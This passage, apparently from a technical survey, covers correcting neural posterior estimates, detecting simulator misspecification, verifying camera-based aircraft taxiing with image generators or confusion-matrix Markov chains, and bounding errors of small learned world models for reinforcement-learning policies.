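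That number can be very large if the network is overconfident. Suppose the posterior is normal and the network's approximation is a normal distribution with the right mean. If the network's standard deviation is twice the correct one, 1,000 weighted draws give estimates about as precise as 660 exact draws would. If it is below about 71% of the correct one, the weights have infinite variance. The estimates still converge, but a few rare draws with very large weights can dominate them. Conservative training therefore helps here even if one does not want a conservative answer.

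The spread of the weights also provides a check for the observation at hand, which expected coverage cannot provide. But if the posterior has two equal peaks and the network covers only one, nearly all the weights will be equal and the check will miss the error. A normalizing flow usually has some density everywhere, so it satisfies the formal condition, but a million draws might include none near the second peak. A common safeguard is to take a tenth of the draws from the prior and use the density of this mixture in the denominator of the weights. No weight can then exceed ten times the largest likelihood, and some draws will eventually land near the second peak, although this is slow if the peak is narrow.

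Sequential Monte Carlo makes the correction gradually. It moves the draws through a series of distributions between the network's output and the posterior:

p_t(θ) ∝ q(θ | x)^(1−t) [p(θ) p(x | θ)]^t

Here t rises from 0 to 1. At each stage the method copies or drops draws according to their weights, then moves the remaining ones at random in a way that preserves the current distribution. For the network with half the correct standard deviation, ten equal stages are enough to keep the variance of the weights finite at every stage. Small random moves may still fail to reach a distant peak.

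Both corrections require the likelihood, but simulation-based inference is used mainly for simulators that do not provide one. An unbiased estimate can replace the likelihood here too, though for complex simulators it may be too noisy to be useful. A second network can instead learn the likelihood, but the result then converges to the posterior under that learned likelihood, including any errors in it.

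### When the simulator is wrong

All the calibration tests above use simulated data. Real data may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*.

One of their experiments uses a model of how people choose between two options. Evidence accumulates as a random walk until it reaches a threshold, and five parameters determine the reaction times. The model's likelihood can be computed, so they could compare the network with Stan, a standard program for sampling from posteriors. They then replaced 10% of the reaction times with ones the model does not account for, such as fast guesses by inattentive participants.

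They measured the difference between two sets of samples by their maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the underlying distributions are the same. The table gives median values.

| Data | Network's posterior against Stan's | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 10% very slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 10% a mixture of both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

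Stan used the same incorrect model as the network, so the gap between their results cannot be due to the model alone; the network also failed to calculate the posterior that the model implies for these data. Because the likelihood is available, importance sampling could in principle close this gap, but it would converge to Stan's answer, which still relies on a model that treats the guesses as real decisions.

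The last column comes from an alarm proposed by Schmitt and colleagues. The first part of their network compresses the data into a short list of summary numbers, and an extra term in the training loss makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. Before using the network on real data, the user compares the summaries of the real data with those of simulated data. The alarm goes off if the discrepancy is larger than in 95% of comparisons between simulated datasets, so setting it up requires no real data.

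In another experiment, the simulator was a neural network that generates images of handwritten digits, and the inference network estimated 20 numbers describing the handwriting style. After training on the digits 0 to 4, the inference network's typical error on those digits was 0.11. On the digits 5 to 9, its typical error was between 0.75 and 0.99, and the alarm value rose from 0.02 to at least 3.5.

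The alarm can only detect differences that affect the summaries. In a task estimating two averages, a network with two summary numbers did not detect a change in the noise level. A network with four did, but its posteriors were also more sensitive to the change. Adversarial examples are harder to detect. Delaunoy cites work showing that tiny changes that a simulated dataset could easily contain can drastically alter a network's posterior.

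Schmitt and colleagues also applied the alarm to a model of the first weeks of COVID-19 in Germany. The real case numbers did not set it off, so they conclude that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own tests with one time series, the alarm caught a version of the model without a compartment for carriers only 63% of the time. It caught nearly all the faulty versions when given five time series, but only one was available for Germany's epidemic.

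Once an alarm goes off, one option is to give the data less influence. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, train a single network for a whole family of posteriors:

p_β(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) p(x | θ)^β

Setting β to 1 gives the usual posterior, and lowering it towards 0 moves the result closer to the prior. In the earlier example with normal noise, β = 0.5 moves the mean from x/2 to x/3 and raises the variance from 0.50 to 0.67. Earlier methods had to run a slow sampler for each new dataset and β, whereas this network needs one pass. On four benchmarks, including a chaotic weather-like system, the network's accuracy was competitive with the samplers' over a wide range of β.

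The user still has to choose β and cannot do so using simulated data, because the ordinary posterior, with β = 1, is best for data that come from the simulator. Real observations with known parameters could help, and Delaunoy describes a method that uses a small number of them to correct the network's posterior. A laboratory can sometimes obtain such data through more expensive measurements, but no one knows the true infection rate of a new epidemic.

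## An aircraft taxiing by camera

Simulation-based inference has a written simulator to work from, but nobody can write a formula for the images an aircraft's camera may record, because they depend on the light, the weather, skid marks, worn paint and everything else in view. A proof about a system that steers by camera therefore needs a stand-in for the link between the aircraft's position and its camera images.

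The usual test case is an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network looks at each image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's offset p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A simple rule turns the estimates into a steering angle φ:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 2 metres off the line and pointing straight ahead, the rule steers it back by about 1.5 degrees. The aircraft then moves according to two equations, where v is the speed, Δt is the length of a time step and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres:

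p_next = p + vΔt sin θ

θ_next = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

The camera and the network are the only parts of this system that are hard to analyse. Researchers have replaced them with either a trained image generator or a table of how often the network misreads the aircraft's position.

### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 images from a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of one runway. They shrank each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels, the format their perception network uses, and trained a conditional GAN on the smaller images. Its generator takes the aircraft's offset, its heading and random noise, and outputs an image of the runway from that position. The noise consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, which represent whatever else can change the image, such as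 how much of a painted dash is in view.

The generator's output has the same format as the perception network's input, so the two can be joined into a single network with four inputs: offset, heading and two noise values. The perception network alone has 128 inputs, one per pixel. Having fewer inputs makes the proof easier because the method divides the range of each input into small intervals, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The joined network also makes it easy to specify which offsets and headings the proof should cover, without having to define which pixel patterns look like a runway, which is very hard.

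Verification tools work best on small piecewise affine networks, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler generator, with four layers of 256 units, to imitate their original one. They also tried training the simpler generator directly against the GAN's second network, but it suffered mode collapse, a common GAN failure, and produced only images of the gaps between the dashes. A proof based on that version would not have covered any image with a dash in it.

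### Computing where the aircraft can go

Katz and colleagues divided the offsets from −11 to 11 metres and the headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 × 128 cells, each about 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verification program found the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can produce for any state in the cell and any permitted noise. The equations of motion then give a rectangle that contains every possible next state. Any cell that overlaps this rectangle counts as reachable.

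Suppose a cell covers offsets from 2.0 to 2.2 metres and headings from 5.0 to 5.5 degrees, and the steering angle can be anything from −5 to −3 degrees. After a one-second step, the offset is between 2.44 and 2.68 metres and the heading is between 0 and 2.5 degrees. That rectangle overlaps at least 12 cells. Each later step starts from all the cells reached in the previous one. If the set of reachable cells stops changing from one step to the next, it will never change again, so a finite calculation covers unlimited time.

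For all starting positions within 10 metres of the centre line and headings within 10 degrees of it, the reachable set shrank to a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stayed there. Katz and colleagues also worked backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edge to find every cell that might lead to them. The aircraft is certain to stay on the runway from any offset on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The calculation was inconclusive for cells near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards, probably because it has no time to turn.

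The proof covers every state in the cells and every sequence of images that the generator can make with the permitted noise. Earlier simulated runs had also looked safe, but they covered only some starting points and images.

### Why many safe states remain unproved

The reachable sets are larger than they need to be. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) traces the excess to two causes. The first is that the method does not track which steering angle goes with which state. In the example above, the upper limit of 2.5 degrees combines the largest heading with the mildest steering, although the controller usually steers hardest when the heading is largest. The second is rounding, because a whole cell becomes a starting point for the next step even if a rectangle touches only its corner.

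Cai and colleagues analyse the network and the equations of motion together to keep each state paired with its own steering angle. They call this composition. To reduce the rounding, they also chain two or more full steps into one large calculation and convert the result to cells only at the end. They call this unrolling. The table gives their results for the taxiing aircraft.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
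|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' | 55 | 661 | Not given |
| Composition | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The final set from the earlier method is 175% larger than the one from two unrolled steps. With a coarser grid or a less well-trained controller, the earlier method could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, while unrolling two steps still could. But unrolling the second step took 77 times as much computing.

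Cai and colleagues also studied a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The controller acts 20 times a second, and the grid divides distance and speed into 10,000 cells. Composition alone proved none of the cells safe, not even those where the car is 60 metres away and barely moving. The earlier method is even looser, so it would fail too.

Rounding explains this odd result. A car at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres in one step, but the cells are 60 centimetres long. The reachable set spills slightly into the next cell, and the method treats the car as if it could be anywhere in that cell. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the car could have covered the whole 60 metres according to this calculation. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulations found crashes starting from 3,463 cells, which leaves 3,868 undecided.

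Slowing the controller down makes the proof easier. With five commands a second instead of 20, only 3.5% of the cells remained undecided, even though the car crashed from slightly more cells in simulation. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same pattern for the taxiing aircraft, where the share of cells they could prove safe fell from 90% with one command a second to 76% with 10 and zero with 100. A faster controller normally steers better, so the share fell because of the proof method, not because the aircraft was in more danger.

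They then replaced the joined network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin of error, which let them analyse a controller that acts continuously. By this analysis, 84% of the cells were safe, provided that the margins were large enough. Verification tools could not determine whether the margin was large enough for about 80% of the cells, and showed that it was slightly too small for a few others. Enlarging all the margins by 10% barely changed the share of safe cells, but most of the checks still failed to finish.

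### Noise as a set of possibilities

A generator with random noise is a stochastic map from states to images. The reachable-set method does not use the probabilities and instead covers every noise value within fixed limits. The result is the kind of nondeterminism that ARIA wanted its modelling language to express.

One advantage is that the proof does not require the probability density of an image, which a GAN usually cannot provide. The proof also holds if the generator's frequencies are wrong. For example, the generator may draw faint centre lines too rarely, but the proof covers them however often they occur. The proof also does not depend on how the noise at one moment relates to the noise at the next. If glare lasts for a whole run, the proof covers that run as long as some noise value produces glare.

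The drawback is that the method treats a rare problem the same as a common one. If one noise value in a million would steer the aircraft off the runway, the method reports the cell as inconclusive, as it would if half of them did. It therefore cannot show that the probability of an accident is below one in a million, the type of statement Safeguarded AI aimed for.

People also have to choose the range of noise values the proof covers. Katz and colleagues found that values near −1 and 1 often gave images with unrealistic marks, so they limited the proof to values between −0.8 and 0.8. Because the generator's noise is uniform, this excludes 36% of the images it would produce. They report that the restriction only slightly worsened the match with the training images, which suggests that most of the excluded images were unrealistic.

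The limits in the braking study are harder to defend. The generator takes four noise values from a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. All four fall within that range about four times in a billion, so the proof covers almost no variation in the scene other than the distance to the vehicle.

### Whether the generator covers the real images

Cai and colleagues state that safety with a GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. Katz and colleagues offer a partial check. For each training image, they use the same kind of optimisation as in the proof to search for the closest image that the generator can make from the same state. In the worst match for the generator they used, the edge line was at a slightly different angle from the one in the training image. The distances were much larger for the generator with mode collapse, so the check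 catches that fault.

However, it only compares the generator with its own training images, which all came from one stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work. Two images with similar pixels can also produce different steering. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which sequences of small image disturbances made the controller leave the runway.

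The proof uses the images only to find the range of steering angles for each cell, so real images do not have to look like generated ones as long as they lead to steering angles within that range. A better check would be to run the controller on new camera images from known positions and count how many lead to steering angles outside the range for their cell. Katz and colleagues compared the network's estimates on real and generated images, and the errors looked similar, but they did not report such a count.

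### A table in place of the camera and the network

The alternative is to leave images out of the model and represent the classifier by its confusion matrix, a table that counts how often it gives each answer for each true class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how to combine such a table with a controller to get a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.

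In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to TaxiNet, the perception network of an experimental taxiing system at Boeing. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, compared with the 8 × 16 grey pixels of the network in the generator studies. To build the table, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions, sorted the offsets into five bands and the headings into three, and counted the answers. They did not need the network's weights for this. The results for heading are below, with each row's proportions in brackets.

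| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (0.957) | 91 (0.043) | 0 (0) |
| Straight | 2,139 (0.304) | 4,748 (0.675) | 148 (0.021) |
| Right | 211 (0.107) | 744 (0.377) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The proportions form a stochastic map from the true heading to the estimated one, composed of a map from states to images and a map from images to estimates. We can't calculate it exactly, because that would require summing over all possible images, but we can estimate it by running the network on sample images.

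To complete the Markov chain, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight. According to the table for offsets, the network reads the offset correctly with probability 0.842. The model treats the offset and heading readings as independent, so the probability of each pair of readings is the product of their separate probabilities. Adding these products for the pairs that lead to each action gives a probability of 0.61 that the aircraft goes straight, 0.12 that it turns left and 0.27 that it turns right. Right turns are more likely than left turns because the network reads a straight heading as left 30% of the time, and the controller tries to correct the apparent error.

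PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, follows all such branches and adds up the probabilities of those that end in an error. An error means the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centre line or more than 35 degrees off course. For an aircraft that starts on the line and points straight, the published model gives a probability of 0.009 of leaving the taxiway within three moves, and 0.017 of exceeding the heading limit.

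These figures are far too high for a real aircraft, partly because the model is so coarse. Each heading band is about 23 degrees wide, and most offset bands are 3.2 metres wide. A single wrong turn from the centre line moves the aircraft a whole band in both heading and offset. The model is more useful for comparisons. For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that rejects an image if the values of certain units in the network match patterns that tend to accompany large errors. The guard rejected 18% of the images, and TaxiNet's accuracy on headings was 76% on the rest, compared with 70% on all the images. The guard also lowered the probability of an error in the Markov chain.

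The calculation is fast, however large the network is. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a model with a horizon of 30 steps.

### How far to trust a count

The table gives a probability of zero for reading a left heading as right, because this never happened in 2,101 images. That does not make it impossible. If the true error rate is r and the images are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n images is (1 − r)^n. The largest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 0.05:

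r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a network makes no errors on 300 images, its error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 10% if there were only 30 images. For the 2,101 images in the table, the upper limit is 0.14%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the probability of an error in the whole system. FACT was much slower than PRISM and could handle only three moves within a two-hour limit. Even that required removing every transition with a count of zero. In the one case where they could calculate the interval with and without those transitions, removing them made very little difference. It could matter more over longer runs, because a misreading left out of the model can't contribute to an accident there.

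The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from one video may provide little more information than a single frame, because the light, the runway and the dirt on the lens are the same in all of them.

### Misreadings that come together

The Markov chain similarly assumes that, once the system is in use, the probability of a misreading depends on the aircraft's current state but not on whether the last reading was wrong. Suppose the network misreads 1% of images, and an accident requires ten misreadings in a row. If the misreadings are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. If they always occur together, perhaps because low sun causes them all, it is 0.01. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so estimating it more accurately would not show which case holds.

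The guard on TaxiNet shows how assuming independence can go wrong. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If each image had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, that would happen about three times in 100 million. But the aircraft hardly moves between images, so whatever caused the first rejection is probably still there. If all ten images always got the same result, the system would give up 17.9% of the time.

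Correlation can also make a system safer than the model predicts. In an example by Badithela and colleagues, a car has to stop for a pedestrian, whom the network recognises with probability 10/15 and mistakes for another object with probability 2/15. From its top speed, the car must slow down at every one of ten steps. Either reading slows it at the first nine steps, but at the tenth the network must recognise the pedestrian. If the readings are independent, the car stops in time with probability (12/15)^9 × 10/15 = 0.089. (The paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895.) If the network repeated its first reading at every step, the probability would be 10/15, or 0.67. Assuming independence can therefore make a system look either safer or less safe than it is.

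### Separate tables for light and dark

If the cause of the correlation is known, one can make a separate table for each condition. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They built a Markov chain for each condition and ran it for two periods of 20 steps. They also counted offset and heading readings jointly in their tables, so they no longer assumed that the two were independent.

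| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at each step | 0.307 |

The aircraft starts on the centre line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9, and the figures are for the worst starting distribution that meets this condition. The last row uses a single table for all images, which amounts to assuming that the light can change at every step. Its result of 0.307 is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one.

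Watson and colleagues summarise each period by a matrix A and a list b. A holds the probabilities of going from each safe state to each other safe state over the period, and b holds the probability of an error from each starting state. For two periods in a row, the error probabilities are:

b_total = b₁ + A₁b₂

The aircraft can fail in the first period, or survive it and fail in the second. Computing the summaries took 80 seconds for TaxiNet. After that, analyzing any sequence of bright and dark periods takes only a few matrix multiplications.

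For an unknown sequence, they look for a condition on the starting distribution. If the condition holds at the start of a period, the probability of an error in that period must be at most ε, and the condition must hold again at the end if there was no error. The probability of an error within k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, the same form as Lobel and Parr's bound. For bright periods alone, ε can be 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.10 after ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they found a condition with an ε of 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.84 after five.

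Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute numbers "with a grain of salt" because their models are highly simplified. Within each condition, the model still draws every reading independently. Dark images may include both wet and dry runways, and if the network does much worse on the wet ones, the same problem recurs within the dark condition. Splitting the data again by wetness would help, but someone has to identify wetness as a factor first, and each table would then rest on fewer images, which widens the confidence intervals.

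### Conservative perception models

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid false assurances from two other sources. The number of test images is limited, and a network's error rate can vary within a band, while the table gives only one rate for the whole band. For example, a network may detect a car 90% of the time from the near end of a band and 80% from the far end. If most of the test images come from the near end, the table will overstate the detection rate at the far end.

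Their method replaces each probability in the table with an interval, in three steps:

1. Divide the distances to the obstacle into bands.
2. For each band, calculate a confidence interval for the average detection probability.
3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, see how much it changes across the band, and widen the interval by that amount on both sides.

For the whole model to be right with 95% confidence, the intervals for all bands must be correct at once. With 20 bands, 99.75% confidence in each interval is enough, because the 20 failure probabilities of 0.25% add up to at most 5%. For a band with no errors in 300 images, this higher confidence doubles the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to 2%. Widening the interval to allow for the curve's change across a band can have a larger effect. If the interval for the average is 0.83 to 0.87, and the curve falls by 0.10 across the band,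 the final interval is 0.73 to 0.97.

Narrow bands need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals start out wider. The model checker then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of safety for any values within the intervals. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these two bounds with the chosen confidence, provided that the fitted curve does not understate how much the detection probability changes within a band. They report that this condition largely held in their experiments but leave the theory to future work.

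They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that has to brake for a parked Toyota. The detector was a version of YOLO11, a widely used vision network. To build the perception models, they recorded 181,000 detection results on 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then let the car brake on its own in another 500 runs, each starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the probability of a crash.

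The intervals from the full method contained this range for every band width tested. Without the widening in step 3, they did so only for narrow bands. Models built from tables with a single number for each band also produced a range of probabilities, because the model of the car's motion allowed several outcomes, but the true value was always outside that range. Ordinary confusion matrices can therefore be misleading even with a lot of data. However, the full method's intervals were often very wide, at least in a related test with a simulated detector.

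The confidence intervals treat the 181,000 results as independent, but they come from only 500 approaches, with about 360 results from each. A band 5 metres wide contains about nine nearly identical frames from each approach, so its effective sample size may be closer to 500 than to 4,500.

Wider intervals do not account for correlated errors either. The proof assumes that the probability of a detection depends only on the car's current state. If that probability is at least 0.97, ten misses in a row have a probability of at most 0.03^10, or about 6 × 10^−16. But if mud covers the lens, the probability of a second miss after the first is close to 1, and no interval with a lower bound of 0.97 or more allows for that.

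### What each stand-in takes for granted

| | Image generator with bounded noise | Table of error rates |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer needs | The network's weights, and a small network | The network's answers on labelled images |
| Assumption about images | Every real image leads to a steering angle within the range for its cell | Each reading has the measured probabilities, whatever came before |
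| Bad conditions that last | Covered if some noise value produces them | Covered only if they have their own table |
| Result | Safe or inconclusive | A probability, or an interval |

Both the generator and the table assume that the aircraft's motion is known, and neither covers conditions missing from the data. The generator is unlikely to produce snow if no training image shows it, and the table has no error rate for snow unless some test images include it. A single image that causes steering outside the range breaks the generator's assumption. The table allows for any image, as long as bad ones are as rare in use as they were in the test and do not cluster.

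Counting how often real images fall outside the generator's ranges would bound the probability that the proof doesn't apply to a run. If none of 300 images, each from a different and randomly chosen run, falls outside, the rate is at most about 1% at 95% confidence. On a 16-second run with one image a second, the probability that at least one image falls outside is then at most 16 × 1% = 16%, even if the images in a run aren't independent. If every image is within the ranges, the proof applies and the aircraft stays on the runway.

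This addition works for the same reason as the additive error bound for chains of stochastic maps, and it weakens just as quickly. For the probability to be at most one in a million over a run of 100 images, the rate per image must be at most 10^−8, and showing this takes about 300 million test images without a failure. Testing complete runs is more efficient, because each run counts as one observation and already includes any correlation between its images. But it would still take about three million accident-free runs of the system whose safety is in question.

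## Small learned world models with a bound on their distance from the environment

The taxiing studies used equations for the aircraft's motion and had to approximate only what the aircraft saw. In reinforcement learning, such equations are often unavailable, and the agent learns by trial and error in an environment that engineers can run but not analyse. The agent's policy, the rule that picks its actions, is usually a neural network, and the environment may have infinitely many states, neither of which a model checker such as PRISM can handle.

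Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, train networks to compress the environment into a finite model that a model checker can handle. They also bound how much results in the small model can differ from those in the environment. Unlike a sound abstraction, the small model may leave out some real behaviour, so any proof depends on the bound.

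### When two states are equivalent

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with choices. It has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a stochastic map P(s′ | s, a) from a state and an action to the next state. States can also carry labels, such as "crashed". Fixing a policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain.

The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. For a harmful event, the corresponding quantity is a discounted probability, in which harm at step t counts as γ^t. This probability approaches the ordinary probability as γ approaches 1.

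Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. Suppose a robot works in two corridors that differ only in the colour of their walls. Matching positions in the two corridors are bisimilar, and merging them changes no value. But if the robot falls with probability 0.10 in one corridor and 0.11 in the other, the positions are not bisimilar, just as they would not be if the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.90.

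The bisimulation distance is a graded version. For a fixed policy, it is the solution of:

d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − γ) |R(s₁) − R(s₂)| + γ W_d(P(· | s₁), P(· | s₂))

R is the expected reward, and W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, with d as the distance between states. d appears on both sides of the equation, which has only one solution. The values of two states differ by at most d / (1 − γ).

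A second version ignores rewards and sets the distance between states with different labels to 1. Suppose the robot either falls or reaches a safe exit in one step, and then stays in that state. "Fallen" and "exit" have different labels, so they are at distance 1, and turning one corridor's outcome distribution into the other's requires moving 0.01 of the probability between them. With γ = 0.99, the distance between the corridors is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is also the difference in their discounted probabilities of a fall.

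### Building the small model

The 2021 method starts with a trained policy and records what happens when it runs. An encoder network turns each state into a code of 9 to 16 bits, so the small model has between 512 and 65,536 states. Some of the bits are copies of the labels. Another network gives the probability of the next code, and a decoder reconstructs the original state. A new policy, called the distilled policy, takes only the codes as input and learns to imitate the original one. It can run both in the small model and in the environment. If the actions are continuous, the method also replaces them with a few discrete ones.

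Training maximises an ELBO, as in a variational autoencoder. One term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other penalises the KL divergence between the encoder's code for the next state and the small model's prediction of it. Without extra measures, the encoder tends to give nearly every state the same code, because a constant code is easy to predict. In one pole-balancing test, only two codes remained in use. Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by rewarding varied use of codes, phasing in the penalty, and replaying rare states more often.

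*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaces the ELBO with a Wasserstein distance between real transitions and those the small model generates. Two extra networks estimate the Wasserstein terms during training. The change avoids the collapse and makes policy distillation up to ten times faster.

They also correct a fault in the earlier model, which predicted codes by drawing each bit independently. In their three-bit example, the next state is the goal with probability 1/2 and each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. Drawing the bits independently gives the goal a probability of only 3/16 and puts 6/16 on codes that stand for no state, including codes for a state that is both goal and unsafe. The earlier method had to repair its predictions after training by counting transitions over 200,000 steps. The newer model draws the bits in order, each depending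 on those before it.

### Two losses and a bound

Two losses measure how well the small model matches the environment:

L_R = average of |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = average of W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

Here φ(s) is the code of state s, bars mark parts of the small model, and φP is the real distribution of the next code. Any two different codes are distance 1 apart, so the Wasserstein distance W equals the total variation distance. Both averages are over the long-run distribution of states and actions under the distilled policy in the environment.

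Let D be the average difference between the value in the environment and the value in the small model. The first reward contributes at most L_R. After one step, the small model may have the wrong distribution over codes, which costs at most γKL_P, where K is the largest difference in value between any two of its states. The remaining difference is γ times the average difference at the next state. In the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so this is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ L_R + γKL_P + γD, which gives:

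D ≤ (L_R + γKL_P) / (1 − γ)

Delgrange and colleagues compute K with two formulas and use the smaller result. The first is K_R / (1 − γK_P), where K_R is the largest difference in reward between two codes and K_P is the largest total variation distance between their next-code distributions. The second is the largest absolute reward divided by 1 − γ, which can be too small by a factor of two when rewards take both signs. Suppose a system earns 0.5 per step in one state and −0.5 in another, and switches between them with probability 0.001 per step, while the model never switches. With γ = 0.9, the system's and model's values differ by 0.088. The second formula gives K = 5 and a bound of 0.045, which is smaller than the actual difference, while the first gives K = 10 and a valid bound of 0.09.

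For the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state, L_R drops out and K is 1, so the bound is γL_P / (1 − γ). If L_P is 0.01, the bound is 0.09 for γ = 0.9 and 0.99 for γ = 0.99. The second bound is almost useless, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. At γ = 0.99, a bound of 0.05 would require an L_P of about 0.0005. Lobel and Parr's sharper calculation would roughly halve the bound of 0.99, but it requires an error of at most 0.01 in every state, whereas L_P is an average.

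The result rests on several assumptions:

- The environment is ergodic, so that under any policy it settles into one long-run distribution over states, wherever it starts. Tasks that keep restarting generally satisfy this.
- Rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2, which usually only takes rescaling.
- The encoder preserves the labels exactly.
- The small model is finite, and the same distilled policy runs in both.

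The condition on labels is easy to meet in a simulator that reports the angle of a pole. If the only input is camera images from an aircraft, meeting the condition would require knowing for certain from the image whether the aircraft had left the runway.

### Estimating the losses from a run

L_R is simple to estimate by comparing rewards. L_P is harder, because it compares whole distributions and a run shows only one next state at a time. Delgrange and colleagues use an upper bound instead. At each step they take the probability that the small model gave to the code that actually came next, and subtract it from 1. The average over T steps is the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates of both losses are within ε of their expected values if:

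T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this is about 33,400 steps. However, dividing by 1 − γ also magnifies the sampling error. For estimating the bound on the discounted probability itself to within 0.01 at γ = 0.99, with 95% confidence, the corresponding formula gives about 150 million steps.

The steps of a single long run depend on each other, as consecutive video frames do, but the proof treats them as independent. The number of steps needed could therefore be much larger than the proof implies.

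The estimate also counts the environment's randomness as error. If the next code is "icy" with probability 0.7 and "dry" with probability 0.3, and the small model has these probabilities exactly right, L_P is 0, but the estimate averages 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42, the probability that two independent draws disagree.

Delgrange and colleagues expect the true L_P often to be lower than their estimates for this reason. But in a deterministic environment the two are equal, because only one next code is possible. Most of their test tasks have deterministic motion in their standard versions, so the large losses there come mainly from compression. For example, suppose a car takes four steps to cross a cell, and all four positions have the same code. A small model fitted by counting transitions predicts that the car stays with probability 0.75 and leaves with probability 0.25. It is wrong by 0.25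 at three of the positions and by 0.75 at the fourth, so L_P is 0.375. Predicting that the car always stays would lower L_P to its minimum here, 0.25, but the car in that model would never leave the cell.

### What the measurements allow

The 2021 experiments used five standard control tasks, and most of the estimated transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues write that these losses bound the difference in value, but their theorem multiplies the losses by γ / (1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99.

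The 2023 study used the same tasks with γ = 0.99 and calculated a discounted probability of failure in each small model. The last column below shows the bound calculated from the study's losses.

| Task | States in the small model | Transition loss | Discounted failure probability | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
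| MountainCar (drive a weak car up a hill) | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum (swing up and hold a rod) | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

Every bound is far above 1, so none of them limits the real probability of failure. Even for LunarLander, the bound falls below 1 only if γ is less than about 0.88, which amounts to looking roughly nine steps ahead.

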